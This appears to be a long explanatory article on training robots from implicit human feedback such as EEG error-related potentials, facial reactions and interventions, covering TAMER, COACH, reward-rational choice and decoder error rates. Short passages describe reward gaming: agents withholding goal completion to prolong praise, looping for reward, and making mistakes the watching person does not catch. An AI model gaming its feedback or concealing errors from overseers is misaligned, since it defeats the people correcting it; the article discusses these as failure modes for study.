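# Learning from human surprise and error detection instead of stated preferences

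## The basic idea: training on the moment a person notices a mistake

A robot or program can learn from signs that a person watching or using it has noticed a mistake. The sign may be a change in the person's brain activity, a wince, a laugh, or the person taking over the controls. Researchers have developed this idea as an alternative or, more often, a supplement to deliberate teaching, in which a person labels examples, picks the better of two behaviours or demonstrates the task. The work draws on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error, and on brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into input for a machine.

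### One wrong reach

Discover Magazine's *How to Train Your Robot with Brain Oops Signals* describes a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that sorts paint cans and spools of wire into two bins while a person watches. The robot might pick up a can and start moving it toward the bin for wire. The sorting job extended a simpler laboratory task. *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, by Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, explains what happens in that task between the robot's wrong movement and its change of course.

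In the laboratory task, the person sits half a metre from the robot, surrounded by curtains that block distractions, and a light shows which of two targets is correct. The arm first moves sideways, which reveals the robot's choice, and a switch under the arm records the moment it lifts off. If the arm goes the wrong way, the person's brain produces an error-related potential (ErrP) within about half a second. This brief response shows up in electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. A decoder, a model trained on that person's earlier recordings, converts less than a second of EEG into one bit, error or no error. If the result is "error", the arm switches to the other target and the face on the robot's screen changes from neutral to embarrassed. When the decoder was wrong, the robot visibly disobeyed the person, which often triggered a second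 response that was easier to classify than the first.

The robot did not learn from these corrections. Each bit corrected one reach, and on the next trial the robot again chose at random, with a 70 per cent chance of being right, no matter how many mistakes the person had noticed. Learning would also require linking the bit to a particular earlier action and changing the rule by which the robot chooses.

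### What there is to update

Reinforcement learning treats the robot as an agent that meets a sequence of situations. Each situation is a state: here, where the arm is and what it holds. In each state the agent takes an action, such as moving left, and its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After an action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores what it did. Training looks for the policy that earns the largest return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

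$$G = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward that arrives $k$ steps from now, and the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a point two steps from now counts for 0.81. The value of a state, or of an action in a state, is the return the agent can expect from there on. If the agent scores a point only for putting the can in the correct bin, picking up the can earns no reward, but it has a high value because it leads to that point.

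Writing a good reward is harder than it sounds. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes the common problems. If the reward comes only at the end of a task, the agent has to try many useless actions. If the reward is badly written, the agent can exploit loopholes. For example, a cleaning robot might dirty a room so that it can clean it again.

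People can supply what the reward leaves out. In a demonstration, a person performs the task and the agent copies the behaviour or infers its goal. In a comparison, a person watches two short clips and says which is better, and a model then learns to assign higher rewards to the preferred clips. Both methods take effort. Some Atari games needed about 5,500 comparisons, and some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, are too hard for most people to demonstrate, though they can tell when the flying is bad.

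### Button presses: the TAMER line of work

Judging how well a task is done is easier than doing it, and *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) uses this in a method called TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A trainer watches the agent and presses a button for good or bad. The agent keeps a model, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, that predicts the trainer's response to action $a$ in state $s$. When a press $h$ arrives, the agent computes the error $h - \hat{H}(s,a)$ and adjusts the model to reduce it. It then takes the action with the highest predicted response.

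This method does not sum future rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already thought about where an action leads, so the trainer's press labels the action directly. A smaller timing problem remains because people take a moment to respond, and a fast agent has done several other things by then. Working out which earlier action a response refers to is called credit assignment.

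Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, handled it with a weight. For an action that ran from time $t_s$ to $t_e$ and a press at $t_f$, the weight is the probability that a human delay falls in the matching interval:

$$w = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} f(t)\,dt$$

They took $f$ to be uniform between 0.2 and 4 seconds. An action that lasted from three seconds to two seconds before the press gets a weight of 1/3.8, or about 0.26. An action that began a tenth of a second before the press gets a weight of zero, since nobody responds that fast. With this rule and 15 minutes of feedback, people trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, often better than they could themselves. Poole and Lee report that a uniform delay curve worked well in these tests and a gamma-shaped one did far worse.

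*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) credits TAMER and related work with a role in many later systems for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods that also shaped ChatGPT. Moving from a button to another signal is a short step, and *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used the trainer's facial expressions.

### From a reaction to a new policy

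*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) uses one of the simplest rules for turning a brain response into a reward. The decoder estimates the probability $p$ that an ErrP occurred, and the reward is $1 - p$. In the paint can example, the arm heads for the wire bin, the decoder estimates $p$ at 0.9, and the agent records a reward of 0.1 for "holding paint, moved toward wire". If a correct reach typically earns 0.8, then after enough reaches the estimated value of the wrong move drops below that of the right one, and the policy shifts toward the right one.

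Designers can also add the signal to an existing reward, as $r' = r + \beta h$ with β setting its influence, add it to the agent's estimate of an action's value, or use it to bias the choice of action directly. In *Robot Learning from Feedback*, Broekens describes a person who gets angry at a cleaning robot that has just broken a vase. The robot has to recognise the anger as feedback about its behaviour and decide which part of its learning process the anger should affect, and it has to do both while it keeps working.

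Methods differ in how they treat the absence of a signal. TAMER makes no update when the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied. Kim's rule instead gives nearly full reward when there is no error response, so an observer who has stopped paying attention will generally look like one who approves. Poole and Lee describe both readings of a missing ErrP, as no feedback or as approval by default, and neither is obviously right.

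### Explicit and implicit feedback

Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, distinguishes explicit from implicit feedback by intent. People give explicit feedback to guide the robot, and its meaning is apparent. Implicit feedback is whatever they convey without that purpose, and the robot has to infer what it means. A smile is explicit feedback if a trainer smiles because the experimenter has explained that smiling teaches the robot, but implicit if someone smiles because the robot did something funny. To keep reactions implicit, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, told participants about the recording but not what it was for.

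Unplanned reactions in a person's face, voice or brain are involuntary. Interventions, in which a person stops, pushes or takes over the agent, are harder to classify. Grabbing the arm is deliberate, but the person usually does it to save the paint can, and any teaching is a by-product. Candon counts corrections as explicit feedback but treats the ordinary physical moves of someone sharing a task with a robot as implicit. For learning, the useful difference is that an intervention often includes a correction, the action the person supplies instead, whereas an ErrP doesn't indicate what the agent should have done.

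### Surprise, error and preference

"The person noticed something" can mean at least three things, and much of the dispute over these methods is about which one a recording has captured.

*Novelty or Surprise?* defines surprise as a mismatch with expectation and distinguishes it from novelty, which means never having met the thing before. A common measure of surprise is $-\log_2 P$, where $P$ is the probability the person gave the event. A failure expected one time in a hundred carries 6.6 bits of surprise, and one expected half the time carries 1 bit, though the can is in the wrong bin either way. Surprise need not be unpleasant. Suppose the arm swings behind the bins by a route nobody has seen it take and drops the can in the right one. The onlooker is startled but sees nothing wrong and does not mind which route the arm takes.

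Error recognition is the judgement that an action was wrong by some standard. The laboratory task at MIT comes close to isolating it. In most of the sessions without live decoding, the robot chose wrongly half the time, so a wrong reach was no more unexpected than a right one. The participants also had no personal stake in left or right, since a light marked a randomly chosen target, but they could still see when a reach was wrong.

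Kim's simulated robot arm carries objects across a cluttered table, and people generally prefer that it keep its distance from the clutter, even when that makes the path longer. If the arm passes close to the clutter every time without touching anything, it makes no error and soon surprises nobody, but people would still prefer that it keep its distance.

Definitions in the field do not always distinguish surprise from error. *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot error as a misalignment between the user's mental model of the interaction and what the robot does, which makes nearly every surprise an error. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) defines errors as "actions not as intended" and lets the people with a stake in the outcome judge what counts as one. The second definition seems better for training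 because it can include failures that everyone expected.

The difference matters because the three would train different robots. An agent that learns only to avoid surprise moves toward whatever the person already expects, including predictable failures. Kim's decoder learned from recordings of people watching a robot violate their expectations, but the thesis then uses it to convey a preference about clearance. The EEG was replayed from an existing dataset, so those people were not reacting to the simulated arm's path, and the result does not show whether a pass that is merely too close would trigger an error response.

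Surprise, novelty and reward are also hard to separate in brain signals. *Novelty is not surprise* finds that each makes its own contribution to the EEG about 300 milliseconds after an event, within the window where decoders look for an ErrP. *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals* reports brain-imaging responses to the improbability of outcomes, whether they were gains or losses.

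The labels used to train a decoder can also differ from the person's own judgment. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, recorded blood-flow changes in the brains of people who watched or steered a robot. The researchers labelled each moment by how far the robot's action fell short of a near-optimal policy, and acknowledge that a participant may have judged the action differently.

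### Why use reactions at all

The usual argument for learning from people's reactions is that people react to machines anyway, so reading their faces with a camera requires no extra effort from them. Deliberate feedback is scarcer. Candon notes that people give less of it as an interaction goes on, tend to stop once the agent seems good enough, and have their own work to do when they share a task with a robot. The argument is weaker for EEG. Recording sessions at MIT took about an hour and a half, including fitting the cap, and in the sessions with live decoding, the first 50 trials were used to collect training data.

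Reactions also arrive during the task, soon after the action that caused them. Poole and Lee point out that a person could perform a task while their brain responses mark which of their own moves were mistakes, which hardly anyone could do with a button. They consider it an open question whether brain signals provide feedback faster or more consistently than deliberate input.

Some people cannot easily give deliberate feedback. Santaniello and colleagues point out that methods that rely on speech or physical demonstration can exclude people with motor or speech impairments. Reading facial expressions is little help to someone who cannot move their face. Brain signals might help, and people with paralysis have long been the main intended users of brain–computer interfaces.

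### What the evidence has to settle

A noticed error is less informative when there are more options. The MIT task had only two targets, so "wrong" was as good as a full correction. With ten bins, "wrong" leaves nine candidates, while pointing at the right bin leaves only one. Cui and colleagues expected reactions to carry less information per minute than deliberate teaching and to be harder to interpret.

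If a robot errs once in ten reaches, a decoder that catches 75 per cent of errors and correctly passes 75 per cent of good actions would raise, on average, 7.5 true alarms and 22.5 false ones per hundred reaches. The ratio worsens as the robot improves. Poole and Lee observe that agents have often learned from poor decoders anyway. One reason is that when false alarms are spread evenly over good and bad actions, the good ones are still flagged less often. False alarms that follow a pattern do more harm, and outside the laboratory nothing screens out distractions. Stiber and colleagues put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway and found that people also reacted to each other, to their phones and to their surroundings. Even a clear reaction can mislead, since people sometimes smile at a robot's mistakes.

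A training signal can be gamed if an agent can change it without changing what it is meant to measure. This has already happened with feedback given by button press. Trainers tend to give more praise than blame, and Poole and Lee describe agents that learned to add up future praise and exploited this by not reaching the goal, since reaching it ended the episode and the praise. With noticed errors, the corresponding problem is concealment. An agent that earns reward whenever no error response appears can raise its score by making fewer mistakes, or by making mistakes that the person does not catch.

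## Theory: what a noticed error tells a learner

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat anything a person does to a robot, such as switching it off instead of letting it carry on, as a choice from a set of options, whether or not the person means to teach. They assume that people tend to choose options with higher reward. The robot cannot see the reward the person has in mind, so it infers which rewards would make the choice sensible.

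### Feedback as a noisy choice

A reward scores trajectories, meaning whole sequences of situations and actions. Pressing an off switch is not a trajectory, so Jeon and colleagues use a grounding function, ψ, that maps each option to the trajectory it would bring about. If the set of options is $C$ and the true reward is $r$, the probability that the person picks option $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

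The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they pick at random, and when β is large they pick the best option almost every time. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their expected reward. The exponential form comes from assuming that people settle for something good enough, falling short of the best option by a fixed amount on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the exponential one requires the fewest further assumptions.

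The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward. After each choice, it multiplies each probability by how likely that choice would be if that reward were the true one, then rescales the results to add up to one.

The paint can robot from the previous section might be considering two candidate rewards as it moves toward the wire bin. Under the first, paint doesn't belong there and carrying on is worth −2. Under the second, the wire bin is fine and carrying on is worth 1. Stopping is worth 0 under both. With β = 1, a person would press "off" with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. If the robot initially considered the two rewards equally likely, the press raises its belief that the wire bin is wrong to 77 per cent.

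### What each choice rules out

If the person always picks the best option, each choice simply eliminates some rewards:

| Feedback | Options | Trajectories the robot compares | Rewards it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The clips themselves | Any that score the rejected clip higher |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | Those trajectories | Any under which another available trajectory is better |
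| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly by each push | Any under which another push gives a better path |
| Switching off | "Off" or doing nothing | Staying put for the remaining time, or carrying on | Any that score carrying on higher |

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. The candidate rewards weigh staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal. If a person compares two routes to the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, that rules out every reward that favours walking on the rug. It doesn't show whether the goal is worth reaching, because both routes end there. A demonstration of the same route does show this, since the person could have led the robot somewhere else. A correction gives about as much information about the rug as a demonstration, but none about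 the goal, because every corrected path still ends there. Switching the robot off is less precise than any of these, because it doesn't show which part of the remaining path was wrong or what would have been better.

Corrections need the most interpretation. A push moves the arm at one moment, and the robot has to guess the whole path the person wanted. Bajcsy, in *Sources of human feedback*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple update for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as path length and distance from obstacles:

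$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R))$$

Here θ holds the weights, Φ adds up the features along a path, $\xi_R$ is the robot's path, $\xi_H$ is the path after the push, and α sets the step size. Suppose the push takes the arm 10 centimetres further from some clutter and makes the path 8 centimetres longer. The rule raises the weight on clearance, as it should, but it also raises the weight on length, as though the person liked long paths. Bajcsy's model of the person subtracts a penalty for effort from the task reward, so a small push may be a compromise between the path the person wants and the effort of pushing the arm onto it.

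*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and descriptions. The scheme assumes that people choose feedback from a set of options because it leads to more reward. Brain responses and facial expressions don't fit this assumption well because people don't choose them that way. The updating step still works without the assumption. A designer can replace the exponential formula with measured rates of how often the decoder reports an error after a real error and after a correct action.

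### When silence is evidence

In the paint can example, the person leaves the robot alone with probability 0.12 if the wire bin is wrong and 0.73 if it is right. Doing nothing therefore favours "right" by about six to one, which is stronger evidence than the press, at a little over three to one. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that earlier methods wasted much of this information by learning mainly from the moments when people stepped in. They model the probability of an intervention as

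$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi_N\big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a_r)] - c\big)$$

where $Q$ is the value of an action in state $s$, $a_h$ is what the person would do, $a_r$ is what they expect the robot to do, and $c$ is the effort of stepping in. $\Phi_N$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A person is more likely to intervene when a robot moves quickly toward a glass jar than toward a plastic one, because more is at stake. Effort matters just as much. If the person's action is better by 2 units, they intervene 84 per cent of the time when $c$ is 1 and only 16 per cent of the time when it is 3. If intervening is that much trouble, silence after a bad action is the normal outcome.

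The person in this model has to decide whether to intervene before seeing the robot's next action, so they rely on what they expect it to do. If they don't intervene, that is evidence that they expected something acceptable. They might fail to stop an unexpected lunge, and the robot would be wrong to treat the lunge as approved.

*RLIF* (2023) uses a simpler model, in which an expert intervenes with a fixed probability once the gap in value passes a threshold. If that probability is 30 per cent, seven in ten bad actions go uncorrected. The model may not describe real people well, so the experiments also included a human operator. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes Expert Intervention Learning, a method that counts every state without an intervention as good, except those shortly before a takeover. It counts those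 as bad, on the reasoning that the mistake came before the takeover. People do seem to wait until something goes wrong, since the eight in *Q-OIL* (2026) tended to intervene when the robot's progress stalled.

This assumes that somebody is watching. Suppose the person at the paint can robot pays attention only a fifth of the time and presses the switch only then. Silence now has a probability of 0.82 if the wire bin is wrong and 0.95 if it is right, so it favours "right" by only 1.15 to one. A press is as informative as before, because only an attentive person presses. If the robot assumes full attention, ten silent passes bring it to odds of about 75 million to one that the wire bin is right. The correct odds are four to one if attention varies independently from pass to pass, and one to one if the person left the room.

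When someone can respond in several ways, their choice of response is also informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot near lava whose supervisor could either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so the supervisor's choice to switch the robot off gave it more reason to avoid lava than the switch-off alone would have. In another, a supervisor who corrected the path when they could have switched the robot off gave it reason to think the goal was worth reaching. The robot learned more when it took these alternatives into account. But when the simulated supervisor chose between the two at random, the extra inference led the robot to badly wrong conclusions.

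### How much information one signal can carry

A yes/no signal that is right with probability $q$, for errors and correct actions alike, carries at most

$$I = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. One bit is enough to settle a yes/no question with equally likely answers. At 90 per cent accuracy the limit is 0.53 bits, and at 70 per cent it is 0.12, so it takes four or five of the weaker signals to match one of the stronger. A signal reaches these limits only if half the agent's actions are errors. If 5 per cent are, the 90 per cent signal carries about 0.12 bits, and even a perfect one carries only 0.29, because "no error" was the likely answer all along.

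A comparison also has two possible answers. A person who picks the better clip 90 per cent of the time also conveys at most 0.53 bits, and less if the clips are nearly equal, because the choice formula then makes the answer close to a coin toss. In practice, though, a designer can choose which clips to show and look for pairs where the learner is uncertain of the answer but a person would find it clear. Reactions are limited to whatever the agent happens to do, and most of that is fine once the agent is competent.

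A demonstration can carry much more information than a yes/no signal. If a person picks one of 1,000 equally likely trajectories and performs it without error, the demonstration conveys about 10 bits. If they perform the intended trajectory only 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise perform one of the others at random, it conveys 8.5 bits. That equals 16 yes/no signals at 90 per cent accuracy, or about 72 at 70 per cent. Collecting many yes/no signals can make up some of the difference. An agent that acts once a second and errs 5 per cent of the time could in principle collect about 7 bits a minute from signals that are 90 per cent accurate, if each reaction were independent of the others.

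These figures measure information about which trajectory the person intended, and many trajectories can indicate the same reward. Jeon and colleagues tested how quickly each kind of feedback narrows down the reward itself, using simulated grids with 50 hidden rewards and error-free answers. Demonstrations ruled out many candidates at the start and then stopped helping. Comparisons worked more slowly but ended with a more precise estimate, and combining the two did best. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) adds that when people perform a task very badly, comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations from the start.

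### Rare errors and false alarms

Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's actions are errors, and a detector catches 80 per cent of them but gives a false alarm on 10 per cent of correct actions. In 1,000 actions, the detector catches 40 of the 50 errors. The other 950 actions produce 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, or about 30 per cent. The detector is still useful, since the probability of an error rises from 5 to about 30 per cent when there is an alarm and falls to about 1 per cent when there isn't.

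Whether the detector is good enough depends on what the agent does with an alarm. A robot with two bins that switches its choice at every alarm would fix 40 wrong placements and ruin 95 right ones, leaving 105 errors, more than twice as many as without the detector. The same detector would have helped the robot at MIT, which was wrong 30 per cent of the time. A learner that waits for repeated alarms does much better, because a second alarm for the same action in the same situation raises the probability of an error from 30 to 77 per cent.

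That last figure assumes the two alarms are independent. If a motor whines whenever the arm turns left, and the noise startles the observer each time, the second alarm adds almost no information, and the agent will learn to avoid turning left.

### Why surprise is not reward

An accurate detector of surprise could still mislead the agent. For example, a person might watch a robot that has one correct action, worth 10 to them, and one faulty action, worth 0, until they know how often it goes wrong. The next table gives each action's surprise, in bits, and its advantage, or how much better it is than the robot's average performance.

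| How often the robot errs | What it does now | Surprise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | Faulty action | 3.3 | −9 |
| 10% of the time | Correct action | 0.15 | +1 |
| 90% of the time | Faulty action | 0.15 | −1 |
| 90% of the time | Correct action | 3.3 | +9 |

Surprise is a fair substitute for error as long as the robot is usually right. When the robot is usually wrong, the correct action is the surprising one, and an agent that treats surprise as a penalty will learn to avoid it. The fault itself hardly surprises a person who has grown used to it, so the robots that are wrong most often would keep their faults. Advantage keeps the right sign in all four rows, but it also shrinks as a fault becomes more frequent, and it reaches zero when the robot commits the fault every time.

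Whether a robot's action surprises someone depends on what they expect of that robot, and teaching it changes those expectations. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that people who have corrected a robot may assume that it will not make the same mistake twice. If it does, they may react more strongly than before, even though the action is no worse. This is more likely with a robot that stores corrections and learns from them in batches, because the person cannot see whether a correction has had any effect yet.

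Determining whether the brain's error response follows surprise or error requires evidence from brain recordings. The theoretical point applies to any reaction that depends on expectations, including deliberate reactions.

### Feedback as a comment on the agent's usual behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people judge the same action differently depending on what the agent did before. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In its first two attempts, the dog walked straight through the green squares for some participants, took a safe but roundabout route for others, and took the best route for the rest. On the third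 attempt every dog took the roundabout route, and the researchers looked at the feedback for its first step.

People who had seen the bad dog gave that step an average of +9.8. Those who had seen the roundabout dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles advantage, which they define as

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

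where π is the agent's current policy, $Q^{\pi}$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following that policy, and $V^{\pi}$ is the value of following it from the start.

The experiment shows clearly that feedback depends on past behaviour, but it supports the exact formula less well. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet people marked it down by 18 points. They seem to have judged it partly against the route they had asked for. This matters for learning from noticed errors because a person with a fixed standard will keep objecting to a fault they have come to expect. The participants were also teaching deliberately, with a slider, so the result may not apply to involuntary reactions. Cui and colleagues' general framework leaves open whether a reaction reflects an action's reward, advantage or optimality, so a designer has to choose one.

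MacGlashan and colleagues then built an algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), that uses feedback as advantage. After each action it changes the policy's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $f$ is the feedback and α is the step size. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback really equals advantage, the policy improves until no small change would help. The trainer can let praise fade once the agent behaves well, and can praise a mediocre action early on and punish it later.

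Using COACH, a trainer taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. With TAMER, the earlier button-press method, it learned only the three simpler behaviours. The comparison is informal, since the only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who knew how COACH worked and used fading praise on purpose.

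### What goes wrong when the agent treats it as reward

TAMER moves its prediction for an action toward the latest feedback, and MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which this makes it unlearn a correct action. They praised a robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, and they praised it once. This praise was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted score for staying still, and the robot drove off. Fading reactions would cause the same problem, because people respond less strongly to good behaviour as they get used to it, and the weaker feedback would lower the prediction.

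Adding up feedback over time creates a different problem. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when an agent treats advantage as reward in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They measured advantage against the best possible policy, so the best action in every state scores 0 and everything else scores less. With exact scores the mistake is harmless, because no sequence of actions can total more than 0 and the agent gets 0 by always taking the best action. Learned scores are rarely exact. If some loop of actions has a positive total, the agent can repeat it forever instead of finishing the task, and if every loop has a negative total, it tries to finish however it can. In 1,080 simulated runs, treating the scores as reward changed performance in 75, and this explanation correctly predicted whether it helped or hurt in 73 of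 those.

The previous section's rule sets the reward at $1 - p$, where $p$ is the decoder's estimated probability that an error occurred. It can have this problem if it is the agent's only reward. Suppose a correct step earns 0.8, a wrong one earns 0.1, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Taking three correct steps to the goal earns 2.2 before the episode ends. Stepping forward and back forever earns 4.7, even though the person notices every step back. Using $-p$ as the reward instead biases the agent toward ending the episode early. A correct route of six steps now earns −0.94, so the agent would prefer to drop the can in the wrong bin immediately, which earns −0.9.

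Both problems go away if the decoder's usual reading for correct actions is subtracted, so that a correct action scores 0. Knox and colleagues made a similar shift in 90 small simulated worlds and removed the difference in performance. They advise against doing it routinely with comparisons, because the shift can change the right answer if people judge clips by reward alone. Comparisons have the same ambiguity as reactions. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect the comparison between two equally long clips, so the data can't determine where zero should be.

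*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compares learning rules under three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward, a 1 or 0 for whether the action was the right one, and advantage. TAMER does badly with immediate reward because it does not account for later rewards. Q-learning, a standard method that adds up future rewards, handles immediate reward and right-or-wrong feedback. It also worked with advantage in a small grid, but Shah and colleagues had no proof for that case. Their proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes an endless run of steps, so it does not cover a task that ends at the goal. The original COACH ignores the discount on future rewards, so it can choose a large distant reward when a smaller one nearby is better. Shah and colleagues corrected this and proved that the new version converges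 with all three kinds of feedback if the trainer is consistent.

### If the robot is wrong about the options

The choice formula depends on what else the person could have done, and the robot usually has to guess what those options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheap one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

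Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids with patches of lava, and gave the robot a wrong list of the routes they could have chosen. They measured regret, which here means the reward lost compared with a robot that had the right list. The median was zero for every type of mistake, so a wrong list often did no harm. The averages were very different:

| The robot's list | Best route available to the person? | Average regret |
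|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would pick the same route from either list, swapping the lists turns every loss into an equal gain. The average is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely. The last row includes a case with a regret of 24.7. In that case, the person may have only bad routes to choose from and pick the least bad, while the robot's list contains only better ones. The robot then mistakes the worst route on its list for the person's favourite and infers that they prefer long routes through lava.

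Realistic habits can cause such errors. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because that is what "goal" means to most people. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot assumed the person had rejected that route, and the regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot too long a list of the person's options rather than too short a one, but this can backfire when the robot interprets silence. A list that is too long normally protects against the worst mistake because it includes everything the person could have done, and so something worse than what they chose. This works only if the person had at least two options, and someone who has left the room or can't reach the switch has only one. If the robot assumes they could have pressed "off", it mistakes their silence for approval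 whenever they would have pressed it.

In Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the robot generates slightly altered versions of the person's movement and learns to score the original higher, so it doesn't need a list of everything the person might have done. This assumes only that the person did better than a small random change would have, which is plausible for a careful demonstration but less so for a hurried shove. The method also addresses a related problem. A robot with a fixed list of features can only attribute a correction to features on that list. If someone straightens a chair leg and the list doesn't include the leg's angle, the robot will attribute the correction to something else, such as distance from the chair. Mehta and Losey's robot learns its reward with a neural network and needs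 no such list.

### If it is wrong about noise or timing

Designers often set β to a fixed value for every kind of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that overestimating β can do serious damage, and that fitting it to data from real people helps even when their mistakes are systematic. Suppose a robot believes that a signal is right 90 per cent of the time when it is really right 70 per cent of the time. If the robot starts at even odds, three alarms about the same action will lead it to put the odds of an error at 729 to one, when the correct odds are about 13 to one. It will then need three contrary signals to return to even odds, and by then it may have stopped trying the action.

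Timing errors are harder to fix with more data. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual human delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, enough time for their robot to choose 6 to 24 actions. They set the delay to 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to deep neural networks, needed a delay of just over a second for its task and trainers. Cui and colleagues add that people sometimes react before the event, as when they see a crash coming. A rule that links reactions only to earlier events would then penalize the approach and never the crash, which may be fair if the approach was the real mistake.

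COACH also spreads each piece of feedback over earlier actions, with less weight on older ones. Ordinary praise lost half its weight after about half a second. A separate, stronger reward, which the trainer used to reinforce a whole sequence of moves, took nearly four minutes to lose half its weight. A person who winces doesn't choose how far back the feedback applies, so the designer has to fix the window in advance. If a robot always pauses after dropping a can, and the person reacts a second after the drop, an assumed delay of half a second puts the blame on the pause, and each further drop reinforces that error.

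## Brain recordings: can error responses be read, and do they mean error or surprise?

A few seconds of raw EEG look like noise, even when the person has just seen a robot make a mistake. To see the error response, researchers average many recordings, aligned to the moment of the mistake, and subtract the average for correct actions. This leaves a short series of peaks and dips, strongest near the midline of the scalp, toward the front and centre.

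The timing of the brain's error response depends on who made the mistake. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews a decade of recordings. When a person presses the wrong key in a speed test, the voltage dips 50 to 100 milliseconds later, and a positive wave follows further back on the head. When a machine makes the mistake, the person has to see it first. The difference between the responses to wrong and right actions then shows a positive peak at about 200 milliseconds, a larger dip at about 250 and a still larger peak at about 320. Studies trace both patterns mainly to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes, but it is unclear how much of the underlying processing they share.

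People tend to produce a smaller error response when they only watch a machine than when they control it. The timing of the response also varies between tasks. When six people watched a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real robot arm, the waveforms were similar in shape and size but peaked at different times.

### From EEG to a yes or no

A learner needs feedback after every action, so it can't wait to average many recordings. *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018) tested how well a decoder can judge single actions. Eleven people saw a square appear to the left, to the right or at the top of a screen and pressed the matching arrow key. A cursor then moved toward the square or away from it in one session, and a small humanoid robot turned its head toward the square or away from it in the other. The programmed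 error rate was 20 per cent in half the blocks and 50 per cent in the rest.

Ehrlich and Cheng first filtered the recordings to keep only activity between 1 and 20 cycles per second, which removes slow drift and interference from the power supply. They also used three electrodes on the face to estimate the signal from eye movements and subtract it.

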